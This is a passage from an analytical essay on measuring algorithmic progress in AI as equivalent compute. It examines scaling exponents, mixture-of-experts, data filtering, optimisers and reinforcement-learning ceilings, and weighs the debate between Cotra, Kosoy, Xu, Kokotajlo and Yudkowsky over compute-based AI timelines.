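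So a recurrent model doesn't necessarily have a bad exponent. The 352-fold gain is relative to the LSTM as people built it before 2017. The gain might be much smaller relative to the best recurrent network that researchers could have designed with a large budget and a few years of work. But they would have needed some of the ideas in xLSTM, several of which came from work on Transformers.

### Whether a new architecture changes the exponent

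Before these experiments, most researchers believed that a new architecture usually changes the constant a but not the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues' *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) and Bansal and colleagues' *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), which found little change in exponents across architectures or optimisers. A common theoretical explanation is that the exponent depends mostly on the structure of the data.

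Bansal and colleagues studied how machine translation improves with more data, not with more compute. In Hoffmann's formula, the compute exponent is pq/(p+q), where p is the exponent for model size and q the exponent for data. If a new architecture raised p from 0.34 to 0.50 but left q at 0.28, the compute exponent would rise from 0.15 to 0.18. The gain from an architecture can therefore grow with compute even if the data exponent stays the same.

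Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in models of speech sounds. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they also found LSTMs more efficient at small scales, which suggests that the two scaling curves cross. The effect is in the same direction as the one Gundlach and colleagues found in a different field.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that Sanderson and colleagues classified improvements as compute-dependent or compute-independent partly by whether a technique appeared only in the largest published models. A technique's appearance only in those models is weak evidence about training efficiency, because developers may adopt it there for other reasons. For example, multi-query attention saves memory when a model is in use but has a training gain of about 1.

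Sanderson and colleagues also tested several techniques in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps.

| Technique | Their classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
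| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The gains classed as compute-independent fell substantially when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results don't support calling these gains constant. Some of the figures also look wrong. In the larger model, both kinds of attention classed as compute-dependent ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1.

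*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* provides more careful evidence, because it fitted a separate training recipe for each architecture so that bad tuning wouldn't distort the comparison. Its best design, which adds layers during training, had a gain of 1.55 over a standard Transformer at 10^20 FLOP. The researchers then trained a model with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run. Its loss matched the predicted curve, and the gain rose to 1.8. They project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

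Under that projection, the gain grows by about 12 per cent per order of magnitude, and the exponent is only about 5 per cent better. The effect seems real, but it is far smaller than the difference between LSTMs and Transformers. A forecaster who treated this gain as constant over three orders of magnitude would be off by a factor of about 1.4.

### Mixture-of-experts

For each token, a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many small networks, called experts, while a dense model uses all its parameters. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts, based on earlier comparisons, because they couldn't test the gain properly in such small models. Forethought argues that twofold is probably too low and that the gain grows with scale.

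The most detailed evidence for that view is from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models and compared designs at budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain over a dense model rose with compute for every mixture-of-experts design they tried. They predicted that a design using about 3 per cent of its experts for each token would have a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP. Their fitted formula implies that this gain rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute.

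To check the prediction, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of which are used for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. The test is strong because it was well outside the range of the fitted data, but a single comparison can confirm only the size of the gain at that scale, not how fast it grows. The mixture-of-experts model also has almost three times as many parameters to store, which a gain measured in FLOP leaves out.

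Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage over dense models widens as model size and training budget grow. Forethought quotes a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP from this work, about five times the roughly 4-fold gain that Tian's formula gives at the same budget for the design described above.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, that the improvement from adding experts shrinks as models grow, though it should remain positive up to at least 900 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues included the amount of training data and the size of each expert in their formula, which may explain the difference. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, derives the same exponents as for dense models when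 it counts only the parameters in use, and identifies conditions under which more experts mainly change the constants. The newer experiments make a growing gain more likely than a constant one, but it can't be extrapolated far with confidence.

### Filters and optimisers that help less at scale

Some gains shrink as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute, but the best with a large enough model and enough passes through the data.

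Filtering training data keeps a small model from using its limited capacity on low-quality text. A large model can learn that text without much harm and still gets something useful from it. Mohri and colleagues found that, with enough training, even adding web pages with their words in random order improved a model with 330 million parameters. Filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat the same pages many times.

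They repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to an archive of 240 trillion. The unfiltered archive should overtake RefinedWeb, a standard filtered version, at about 10^30 FLOP. That is around a thousand times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, so filtering still makes sense for today's developers. The crossing point is very uncertain because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in data.

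*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar reversal with pairs of images and text, once the model had seen each filtered example about 32 times. A developer can respond by loosening the filter. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of text to keep rose with compute. At 10^23 FLOP, the predicted optimum was the top 10 per cent of one collection and the top 30 per cent of another. The gain from a fixed filter can therefore disappear while the gain from choosing a suitable one persists, so it is important to specify which of these counts as the algorithm.

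Researchers disagree about whether the gain from better optimisers grows or shrinks with scale. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) thoroughly tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, then compared them. The best alternatives, such as Muon, were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of about 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. From this trend, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. They also found that changing a single setting in a popular AdamW recipe could double its speed. Many of the larger gains that other researchers had reported therefore came from a badly tuned baseline.

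Later results are more favourable to Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) changes how the optimiser controls the size of the parameters and reports a speedup of 20 to 30 per cent at 1.2 billion parameters that grows with longer training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites work in which Muon has a steady 40 per cent advantage when its settings are adjusted correctly for each model size. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a version of Muon also outperformed AdamW in a model with 72 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, where it could process more text between parameter updates. If better settings reverse the trend, the earlier settings probably caused at least part of the decline.

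*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that the difference in loss between models trained with Muon and those trained with AdamW shrinks as models grow. A constant compute gain would also produce smaller differences in loss at larger scales, so this doesn't show that the gain shrinks. But in the same experiments, models trained with AdamW could overtake those trained with Muon after fine-tuning, a later round of training on specialised text. The Muon models forgot more of what they had learned before, and the larger the model, the less training data AdamW needed to overtake Muon. So Muon's compute gain over AdamW can be above or below 1, depending on whether researchers measure performance before or after fine-tuning.

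### Progress relative to which algorithm?

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all have the same design but are trained with more compute each year. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, which is more than a hundredfold in a decade. Their gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

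If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and the exponents are 0.067 and 0.093, the gain over LSTMs grows by 48 per cent a year when defined by saved compute and by 73 per cent when defined by extra compute. Both are close to the paper's figure. The figure of zero depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts is worth a constant factor of 2. If its gain instead rises by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, as Tian and colleagues' formula implies, the same series improves by about 15 per cent a year against dense Transformers.

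Both rates are correct, but they measure progress from different baselines. A developer who already uses dense Transformers has nothing more to gain from the switch away from LSTMs. The historical rate measured from an old baseline can therefore be fast even if there has been little or no progress relative to the methods people use now.

The baseline for a 2020-equivalent FLOP has to be the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer. The 352-fold part of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain therefore doesn't count, which leaves a gain of about 10-fold at the compute of 2023. This is probably a slight overestimate, because some of the smaller improvements were also available by 2020. Applying the full gain since 2012 to 2020-equivalent FLOP would count the Transformer twice.

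The answer also depends on whether "2020 methods" includes Kaplan's rule for splitting compute. At the scale of 2023, this changes the answer by a factor of 3.7. At Cotra's central estimate of 10^35 FLOP, the paper's equation gives a factor of about 3.6 million, so a run that followed Kaplan's rule would do no better than one of about 3 × 10^28 FLOP that followed Hoffmann's. This extends Hoffmann's formula eleven orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla, and no sensible developer would follow a bad rule that far. But it shows how much the answer can depend on whether the unit refers to the methods published in 2020 or to what the researchers of 2020 could have worked out. Cotra allowed those researchers about two to five years, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan's rule within that time, after two years.

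## Diminishing returns and the case where no amount of compute is enough

Kaplan's rule would waste most of a very large compute budget, but extra compute would still improve the model. Converting algorithmic progress into equivalent compute is harder when extra compute stops helping. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that forecasts based on biological quantities, such as Cotra's, never work. In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether 2020-equivalent FLOP meant anything.

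Kosoy was replying to a claim that growth in compute had driven more of AI's progress than growth in research effort. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method behind classic chess programs, could match the Go program AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, and whether a chatbot like Eliza could be scaled up to compete with GPT-3. Eliza, from the 1960s, applied scripted rules to users' input, so a faster computer would have sped up its answers without improving them.

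Her argument has four steps:

1. The algorithms of 2020 may reach a point where more compute yields very little.
2. Beyond that point, matching a later algorithm would take an astronomical amount of compute, or be impossible.
3. Nobody can then usefully state the later system's needs in 2020-equivalent FLOP, or say how many 2020 FLOP a later FLOP is worth.
4. A forecaster could still extrapolate the compute-performance curve, but only by assuming that it keeps its shape across paradigms, and Kosoy saw no reason why it would.

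### Slow returns and hard limits

Diminishing returns alone don't prevent the conversion, since every power law has them. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^32 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^27. That is 280,000 times as much compute, far more than anyone can buy, but still a finite amount. The conversion fails outright only if the old method's performance has a limit that the new method can exceed.

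In practice it can be hard to tell which case applies. Hippke (2021), in *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, gave old chess programs the computing power of modern machines. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, which is a usable conversion rate.

Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, did much worse. Hippke let it examine about 200 times as many positions per move as it could on a computer from 1994. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same hardware, it drew 18 and won none. The extra compute raised its Elo rating, the usual measure of a chess player's strength, by 274 points, but it was still 941 points behind. If each further tenfold increase in compute added as many points as the average so far, Rebel would need about 70 million times more compute to catch up. Hippke found that the gains shrink as compute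 grows, so the real figure would be higher.

In the other direction, Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining 800 times fewer positions. The compute saved at Rebel's level is therefore a modest multiple compared with the enormous extra compute Rebel would need to reach Stockfish's level. Hippke described the shrinking gains with a double logarithm, a curve that keeps flattening but has no ceiling. If that curve is right, Rebel could catch up given a finite amount of compute, but nobody will ever have that much. In practice, then, Kosoy's second step doesn't need a hard limit.

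### Limits set by the data and by the method

The unpredictability of text limits every method equally, but a shortage of data can limit an old method more than a new one. In Hoffmann's formula, enlarging the model removes the penalty for its finite size but not the penalty for limited data, which is 0.24 with 370 billion tokens. A new method that learned twice as much from each token would cut the data penalty to about 0.20. If developers have plenty of text, the old method can match this by training on twice as much, so the improvement is equivalent to doubling compute. If they have no more text and use each token once, the old method can't match it with a model of any size, so the improvement has no finite compute equivalent.

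In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. The standard recipe was to repeat the text and enlarge the model. Beyond a certain point this increased the loss because the models overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training text that don't help with new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

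Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's parameters small. Loss then fell steadily with model size, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models with 300 million parameters each. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 with better settings. Averaging just three of these models was enough to bring the loss below 3.43.

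If those limits are right, the compute-equivalent gain from averaging has no finite value. The limits are extrapolated from a handful of models, but repeating the experiment changed the estimated limit for single models by at most 0.02, much less than the differences between the recipes. Kim and colleagues could still express the improvement as an equivalent amount of data, estimating that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match their best one, even with infinite compute.

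*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) examines an earlier formula for training on repeated text, which predicts that a larger compute budget can increase the loss. The paper attributes this increase to weak protection against overfitting and concludes that averaging models can restore steady improvement.

Kosoy had anticipated this problem when she doubted that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, could match modern image recognition with the same training data and any amount of compute. But Cotra's unit is based on the assumption that the researchers of 2020 have all the data they need, so a method that halves the need for data is equivalent to a finite multiple of compute in that unit. Weight decay and averaging also both predate 2020. The limit of 3.43 applies to only one recipe, and researchers with a huge budget and a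 few years would probably have tried others.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Some of the clearest measurements of saturation come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on such training, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held back from training, and fitted this curve:

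pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. If two recipes differ only in M, switching to the one with the lower M is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. If their ceilings differ, no amount of compute takes the recipe with the lower ceiling past that ceiling.

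The table gives the fitted ceilings for several runs. The last column follows from the formula.

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours for half the gain | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| More attempts per training step | 0.645 | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,200 | 16,000 |

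Allowing longer answers slows training at first but eventually gives a better model, so someone who compared the runs early on would wrongly choose the one limited to shorter answers.

One small technical fix raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generated answers and the chips that trained the model did their arithmetic slightly differently, which disturbed training, and the fix was to use more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Yet when Khatri and colleagues removed this fix from their final recipe, the ceiling hardly changed. When they removed each of the other components in turn, the ceilings also stayed within the margin of error of 0.02, and the main differences were in speed. The same fix therefore has no finite compute-equivalent gain in one recipe and a modest one in another.

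This makes it hard to separate improvements that raise the ceiling from those that only help reach it faster. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) tries to do so, listing training data, the quality of the program that checks answers, and architecture as raising the ceiling, and numerical precision as affecting only the speed. The first of the two precision experiments contradicts that classification of precision, and the second supports it.

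All these ceilings also apply to a fixed model that practises repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, although its earlier training had presumably used more. A developer who reaches a ceiling can put more compute into a larger model or into generating new problems. Kosoy's argument holds only if returns saturate for every use of compute that was open to researchers in 2020, and these experiments show saturation for only one use at a time.

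### Seeing a ceiling in advance

Khatri and colleagues could predict the ceiling of their longest run fairly well. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours that levelled off at a pass rate near 0.65, and it matched the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same early data predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out some of the earliest measurements. The choice of formula therefore affected whether the method seemed able to solve every problem or only two thirds of them.

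Later experiments had the same difficulty. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted two curves to its scores, one with a ceiling and one that rose by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Over that range, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. The researchers then continued training to nearly twice the compute. A run on 48,000 maths problems stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, but a second run that added 5,000 coding problems levelled off.

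A test score can't rise above 100 per cent, so the curve without a ceiling must eventually stop fitting, but the early data didn't show when. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models only the part of the curve before saturation because its runs were too short to estimate the ceiling reliably. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which covers models that learn to prove theorems, reports estimated ceilings that change little when some of the data is left out. It still recommends using these estimates only to supplement long runs, since nobody can observe the true limit.

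Extrapolating 2020 methods to 10^35 FLOP spans about twelve orders of magnitude, rather than a factor of two. Kosoy is therefore right that these methods may saturate first, and nobody can currently show whether they will.

### The reply that progress is predictable

Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kosoy that algorithms saturate. In his model, adding compute to an algorithm helps a lot over some range and then brings steeply diminishing returns, and a new algorithm mainly extends that range. But he thought saturation did not make the conversion useless, because each new algorithm would be better than the last by a predictable ratio. Forecasters could therefore still convert later FLOP into 2020 FLOP at a rate of 1 to N.

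Kosoy replied that if 2020 algorithms saturate, they can't match a later algorithm without an astronomical amount of compute, so it is unclear what the ratio refers to. One possible answer is to multiply ratios measured at different scores. Suppose method A levels off at a score of 60, method B at 80 and method C at 95. B reaches 50 with a tenth of A's compute, and C reaches 70 with a tenth of B's. Together, the two tenfold gains make switching from A to C equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute, even though A could never score 70.

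Economists do something similar when they link price indexes across decades in which the goods on sale have changed. A chained ratio could be a good measure of how quickly algorithms improve, but it no longer describes an amount of compute that anyone could use with method A. Cotra meant her 10^35 FLOP as an amount that researchers could use with the methods of 2020, so dividing it by a chained ratio mixes two units.

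Xu's model also creates a problem for the three horizon anchors, to which Cotra gave the most weight. These anchors assume that training compute depends on model size roughly as it did for the neural networks of 2020. Kosoy pointed out that if those methods soon reach their limits, researchers will switch to others, for which the relation could be completely different. Kokotajlo, who defended Cotra's framework in the same discussion, agreed that these anchors deserved less weight than she gave them, but still thought them reasonable.

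### The reply that 10^35 FLOP would be enough

Kokotajlo denied Kosoy's second step, at least for the system that matters to the forecast. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods, for the reasons in his thought experiment. If so, the conversion works at the transformative level even if those methods saturate above it. A later algorithm that needs 10^30 FLOP for the same result is worth 100,000 times the compute at that level, however the two algorithms compare at other levels.

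Kosoy answered that she had asked what the number meant, not how large it was. If the number exists, though, it fairly clearly means the compute the researchers of 2020 would have needed to succeed. Kokotajlo's reply doesn't provide a way to predict the later algorithm's 10^30. Forecasters have to estimate that from gains at levels of performance already reached, which again relies on the assumption about the shape of the curves. A forecast like Cotra's therefore needs both Kokotajlo's reason to think a conversion rate exists at the transformative level and Xu's reason to think people can predict it.

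Kokotajlo later became somewhat less confident. In a comment beneath *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that the scaling laws would level off within six orders of magnitude of the compute used in 2020, and said this had arguably happened to LSTMs. If the scaling laws did level off, he expected the automated bureaucracy to fail, and probably OmegaStar too, but thought the other three projects would be less affected. The small LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained improved more slowly rather than levelling off, so they don't support his example, although LSTMs could still level off beyond the range tested.

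Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, so developers have covered almost four of those six orders of magnitude, and their models have kept improving. This is only weak evidence about the methods of 2020, because developers have changed their methods since then.

Cotra had also allowed for Kosoy's worry by giving a 10 per cent probability that none of her anchors would be enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether 10 per cent is too low. Someone who shares Kosoy's doubts can raise the figure and still use equivalent compute as the unit.

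### Exhaustive search

The amount of compute needed is guaranteed to be finite if it can be used to search for new designs. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* calls it obvious that enough compute would produce transformative AI, since neural networks can approximate practically any function and researchers can always search through possible designs. The search is necessary because the approximation theorems establish only that a suitable network exists, not how to find it.

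Trying every possible program would eventually find a transformative one, if such a program exists and there is a test that recognises it. But the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text. Spending one FLOP on each would take about 10^301 FLOP, compared with 10^41 for Cotra's evolution anchor, and a transformative program would probably have to be longer than 1,000 bits.

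Milder forms of search can be practical. Cheng and colleagues gave models 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On many of the maths tests, the original model solved more problems this way than the model they had improved with reinforcement learning, although the improved model did better with one attempt. On a planning task called BoxNet, the original model solved 34 per cent of the problems in 1,024 attempts, while the improved one solved 9.9 per cent in one attempt and 51 per cent in 1,024. More attempts can make up for worse training, but only where something can check the answers, and here only because the original model's guesses were already fairly good.

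Exhaustive search is also not specific to 2020, since people could have described it in 1950 and it would have needed about the same number of operations. If it counts as a 2020 method, it puts an upper limit on the compute required, but that limit doesn't reflect anything researchers had learned by then. Yudkowsky made a related criticism of an older estimate based on evolution, which put the requirement at 10^43 operations. He considered it a predictable overestimate because the main attraction of copying evolution was that it required no idea of how to design a mind.

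A forecaster who started from 10^301 FLOP and assumed that the requirement halves every two and a half years would predict that it takes about 2,200 years to fall to 10^35 FLOP. But someone could invent a method next year that needs only 10^30 FLOP, and the original estimate has no bearing on how likely that is. Cotra's model avoids this problem by grouping everything well above the evolution anchor into one category, so 10^60 FLOP, 10^301 FLOP and infinity all have the same effect on the forecast date.

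## Whether a change of paradigm can be counted as extra compute

Yudkowsky's main objection to Cotra's forecast would stand even if the methods of 2020 could succeed with enough compute. He argued that the builders of human-level AI will use a different method that consumes compute in a different way, rather than a more efficient version of the method she imagined. He saw no reason why a steady halving time should describe that switch.

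Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive with that speed. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought Yudkowsky was being unfair, since Moravec seemed to expect the big effects of AI some time between 2010 and 2030.) In Moravec's day, people wrote a chess program and then ran it, and most AI systems had no large training phase. Developers now use far more compute to train a model than to run it once. Moravec's forecast was about speed, while Cotra's is about the total number of operations in a training run. The change of paradigm altered which quantity of compute seemed to matter, and it would have been hard to capture that with a yearly discount.

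### Two tests from history

Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a dialogue with an imagined Open Philanthropy, which replies that Cotra's model already includes better algorithms. He answered by applying her rate of progress to the past. If it were right, he thought, two things should be possible:

- A model built without Transformers, or any other technique invented after 2017, should match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, with only about twice the compute.
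- A program built with the methods of 2006 should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

The first prediction is far too low. Most estimates for 2017 are that an older network would have needed about 20 to 77 times as much compute as the Transformer. The ratio also seems to grow with scale. If training GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small models imply that an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much. Because these ratios are still finite, they support the idea of a conversion rate, at least at that scale, but not Cotra's particular rate.

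The test also uses a two-year window that happens to contain a jump. A 60-fold gain in two years means the compute required halved every four months. If the same gain is spread over the twenty years between the LSTM's introduction in 1997 and the Transformer's, the compute required halved every 3.4 years. A 1,300-fold gain over those twenty years means it halved every 1.9 years. Both rates are close to those Cotra assumed, although this leaves out everything else that improved in those two decades.

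Go is a harder case, because a developer in 2006 could do much less with extra compute. AlphaGo used deep neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. In 2006 researchers struggled to train networks with more than a few layers, because the signals used to adjust each layer shrank or grew too much as they passed through the network. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just starting to publish a way around this problem.

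Yudkowsky gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 combined the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. A developer today would probably train one larger model instead, but in 2007 wider networks didn't help much and deeper ones didn't work, so averaging more models was about the best use of more compute.

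The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the debate, that a program could in principle play Go by searching the entire tree of possible games. This puts a finite upper limit on the compute that 2006 methods would have needed to match AlphaGo's level of play, but Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so the limit is too high to be useful.

Cotra gave a more practical answer in the comments beneath Yudkowsky's essay. She thought a good team, given the few years of work her unit allows, could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier "with somewhat more compute", and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more. She wasn't sure of the ratios.

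Under her definition, the answer for 2006 depends mostly on whether the team would have invented deep learning. Some of the fixes that later made deep networks trainable were simple, such as better starting values for the parameters, and a team that could run millions of experiments might well have found them. The team might have needed only a modest multiple of AlphaGo's compute if it had found them, and an astronomical amount if it had not. A conversion rate exists in both cases, but it mainly reflects a guess about what the team would have discovered and depends little on how efficient the methods of 2006 were.

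Progress within the new paradigm was again easy to convert into equivalent compute. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* cites OpenAI's finding that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, one year later with an eighth of the compute. By the lower of Yudkowsky's two figures, a gain that large would take a decade.

### Jumps that average into a trend

Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra's halving time was meant as an average, with some tasks improving much faster than others. In the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, he suggested that ordinary progress was probably slower than a halving every 2.5 years and that occasional breakthroughs were much faster. He expected the combined rate to be faster than Cotra's, but hard to predict because it depends heavily on when the breakthroughs come.

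How well this works depends on the size of the jumps. Suppose better methods make compute a million times more valuable over twenty years, an average of one doubling a year. If the gain comes from ten fourfold improvements at regular intervals, a forecaster who extends the trend will never be far wrong. If it comes from a single millionfold improvement, the trend will be wrong by orders of magnitude for much of the period.

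Even small jumps leave a lot of uncertainty if they arrive at random. With an average of ten fourfold improvements in twenty years, the actual number will typically differ from ten by about three, which changes the total gain by a factor of about 80, equal to more than six years of progress on the trend. With an average of one millionfold improvement in twenty years, there is a 37 per cent chance that none arrives in that time.

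Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that growth in compute causes much of what looks like separate progress in methods. More compute lets researchers run more experiments, and it makes methods that need a lot of compute more attractive. Alexander sums up this view in *Biological Anchors* as "once the compute is ready, the paradigm will appear". Compute grows fairly smoothly, so if new paradigms follow it closely, their arrival should be roughly predictable too.

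Kosoy interpreted a similar model, Xu's, as implying that researchers find the best method for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. History only partly fits this. Deep learning did need fast chips to become worthwhile, but another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the modern chess engine Stockfish beats older engines even on old hardware, as long as the hardware has enough memory to load it. Stockfish's improvements could have come much earlier if somebody had thought of them.

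To estimate the size of the effect, Christiano calculated that a team with chess software from twenty years later could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 3.5 years, which is the slowest rate Cotra used. But he deliberately chose a modern engine without a neural network, so his comparison mostly covers steady improvement within one paradigm. It is therefore weak evidence about a change of paradigm, though it is good evidence that steady improvement converts well into compute at the 1995 level of play.

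### A bound that needs no conversion

Cotra had another answer that doesn't require converting the new paradigm into compute. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, quotes it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Once developers can afford to build transformative AI by one route, somebody will plausibly build it by that route or a cheaper one. A forecast for the known route therefore gives a rough latest date, and a better paradigm can only bring that date forward.

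Cotra recognised that this would make her probabilities too low in the long run, because she thought it especially likely that people would have found a completely different path by a date such as 2075. She expected her probabilities for the next few years to be too high, because developers might have enough compute but lack the datasets or testing they needed. She also suspected that other distortions pushed her estimates up, so she treated her median as a central estimate rather than a bound.

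This is a good reply to the charge that she ignored paradigm changes. It removes the need to predict what a new paradigm will be worth, but it still requires the known route to work and to get cheaper at roughly the rate she assumed. Yudkowsky doubted the route would work. He suspected the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate for the brain and trained with the techniques of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably succeed, given decades of further innovation.

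Yudkowsky's doubt also weakens his case that Cotra's date is too late. If the known route fails and nobody has found another, human-level AI could easily arrive later than she predicted. He let his imagined opponents make this point and admitted there was "some justice" in it. He then separated his claim that the biological estimates give almost no information about dates from his claim that Cotra's dates were too late, which he based on his own view of the field.

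Alexander noticed the same difficulty. A new paradigm can also require more compute than the old one, as deep learning did compared with the programs Moravec knew. Alexander still thought Yudkowsky had identified a real gap, because Cotra's smooth term covers ordinary scientific progress but not paradigm shifts.

### No shift so far

Four years later, Alexander returned to the question in Astral Codex Ten and concluded that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky meant had occurred. The scaling laws had mostly held, and people could still express better methods as a multiple of compute. He saw only two kinks in the recent history of AI. Growth in the size of training runs sped up around 2010, before Cotra made her forecast. Around 2024, the length of tasks that models could complete began to grow faster, when developers taught them to use more compute while answering. He found the second interesting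 but thought it was probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

This supports Cotra only moderately, because Yudkowsky had not predicted a new paradigm by 2026. He said that if human-level AI came in 2025, it might well use technology similar to that of 2021, and that three decades would be long enough for some big shifts. As Alexander describes the argument, either deep learning succeeds sooner than Cotra expected, or researchers replace it while they wait. So far the first possibility looks more likely, and it doesn't require a new paradigm. Yudkowsky's guess that GPT would level off soon after GPT-3 looks less accurate, although developers have since changed much of the design he had in mind.

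Yudkowsky's argument also covers smaller changes. He gave mixture-of-experts as an example of a "relatively small paradigm shift" that could upset Cotra's calculation if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. He didn't expect it to lead anywhere, but it has become a standard way to build large models. Tian and colleagues predicted a sevenfold gain from a very sparse version, which would take nearly six years at Cotra's fastest rate.

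So a small shift can easily spoil a forecast and still be straightforward to count as compute. Yudkowsky's essay treats two problems as one. The first is that nobody can predict how large the next gain will be or when it will come. The second is that a gain might have no sensible compute equivalent. Mixture-of-experts is an example of only the first problem.

### Reasoning models and two kinds of compute

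The change that Alexander dates to 2024 is harder to count as extra compute. A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before answering, and developers use reinforcement learning to make those steps more useful. The model can therefore match one that took much more compute to train, but it uses more compute for every answer.

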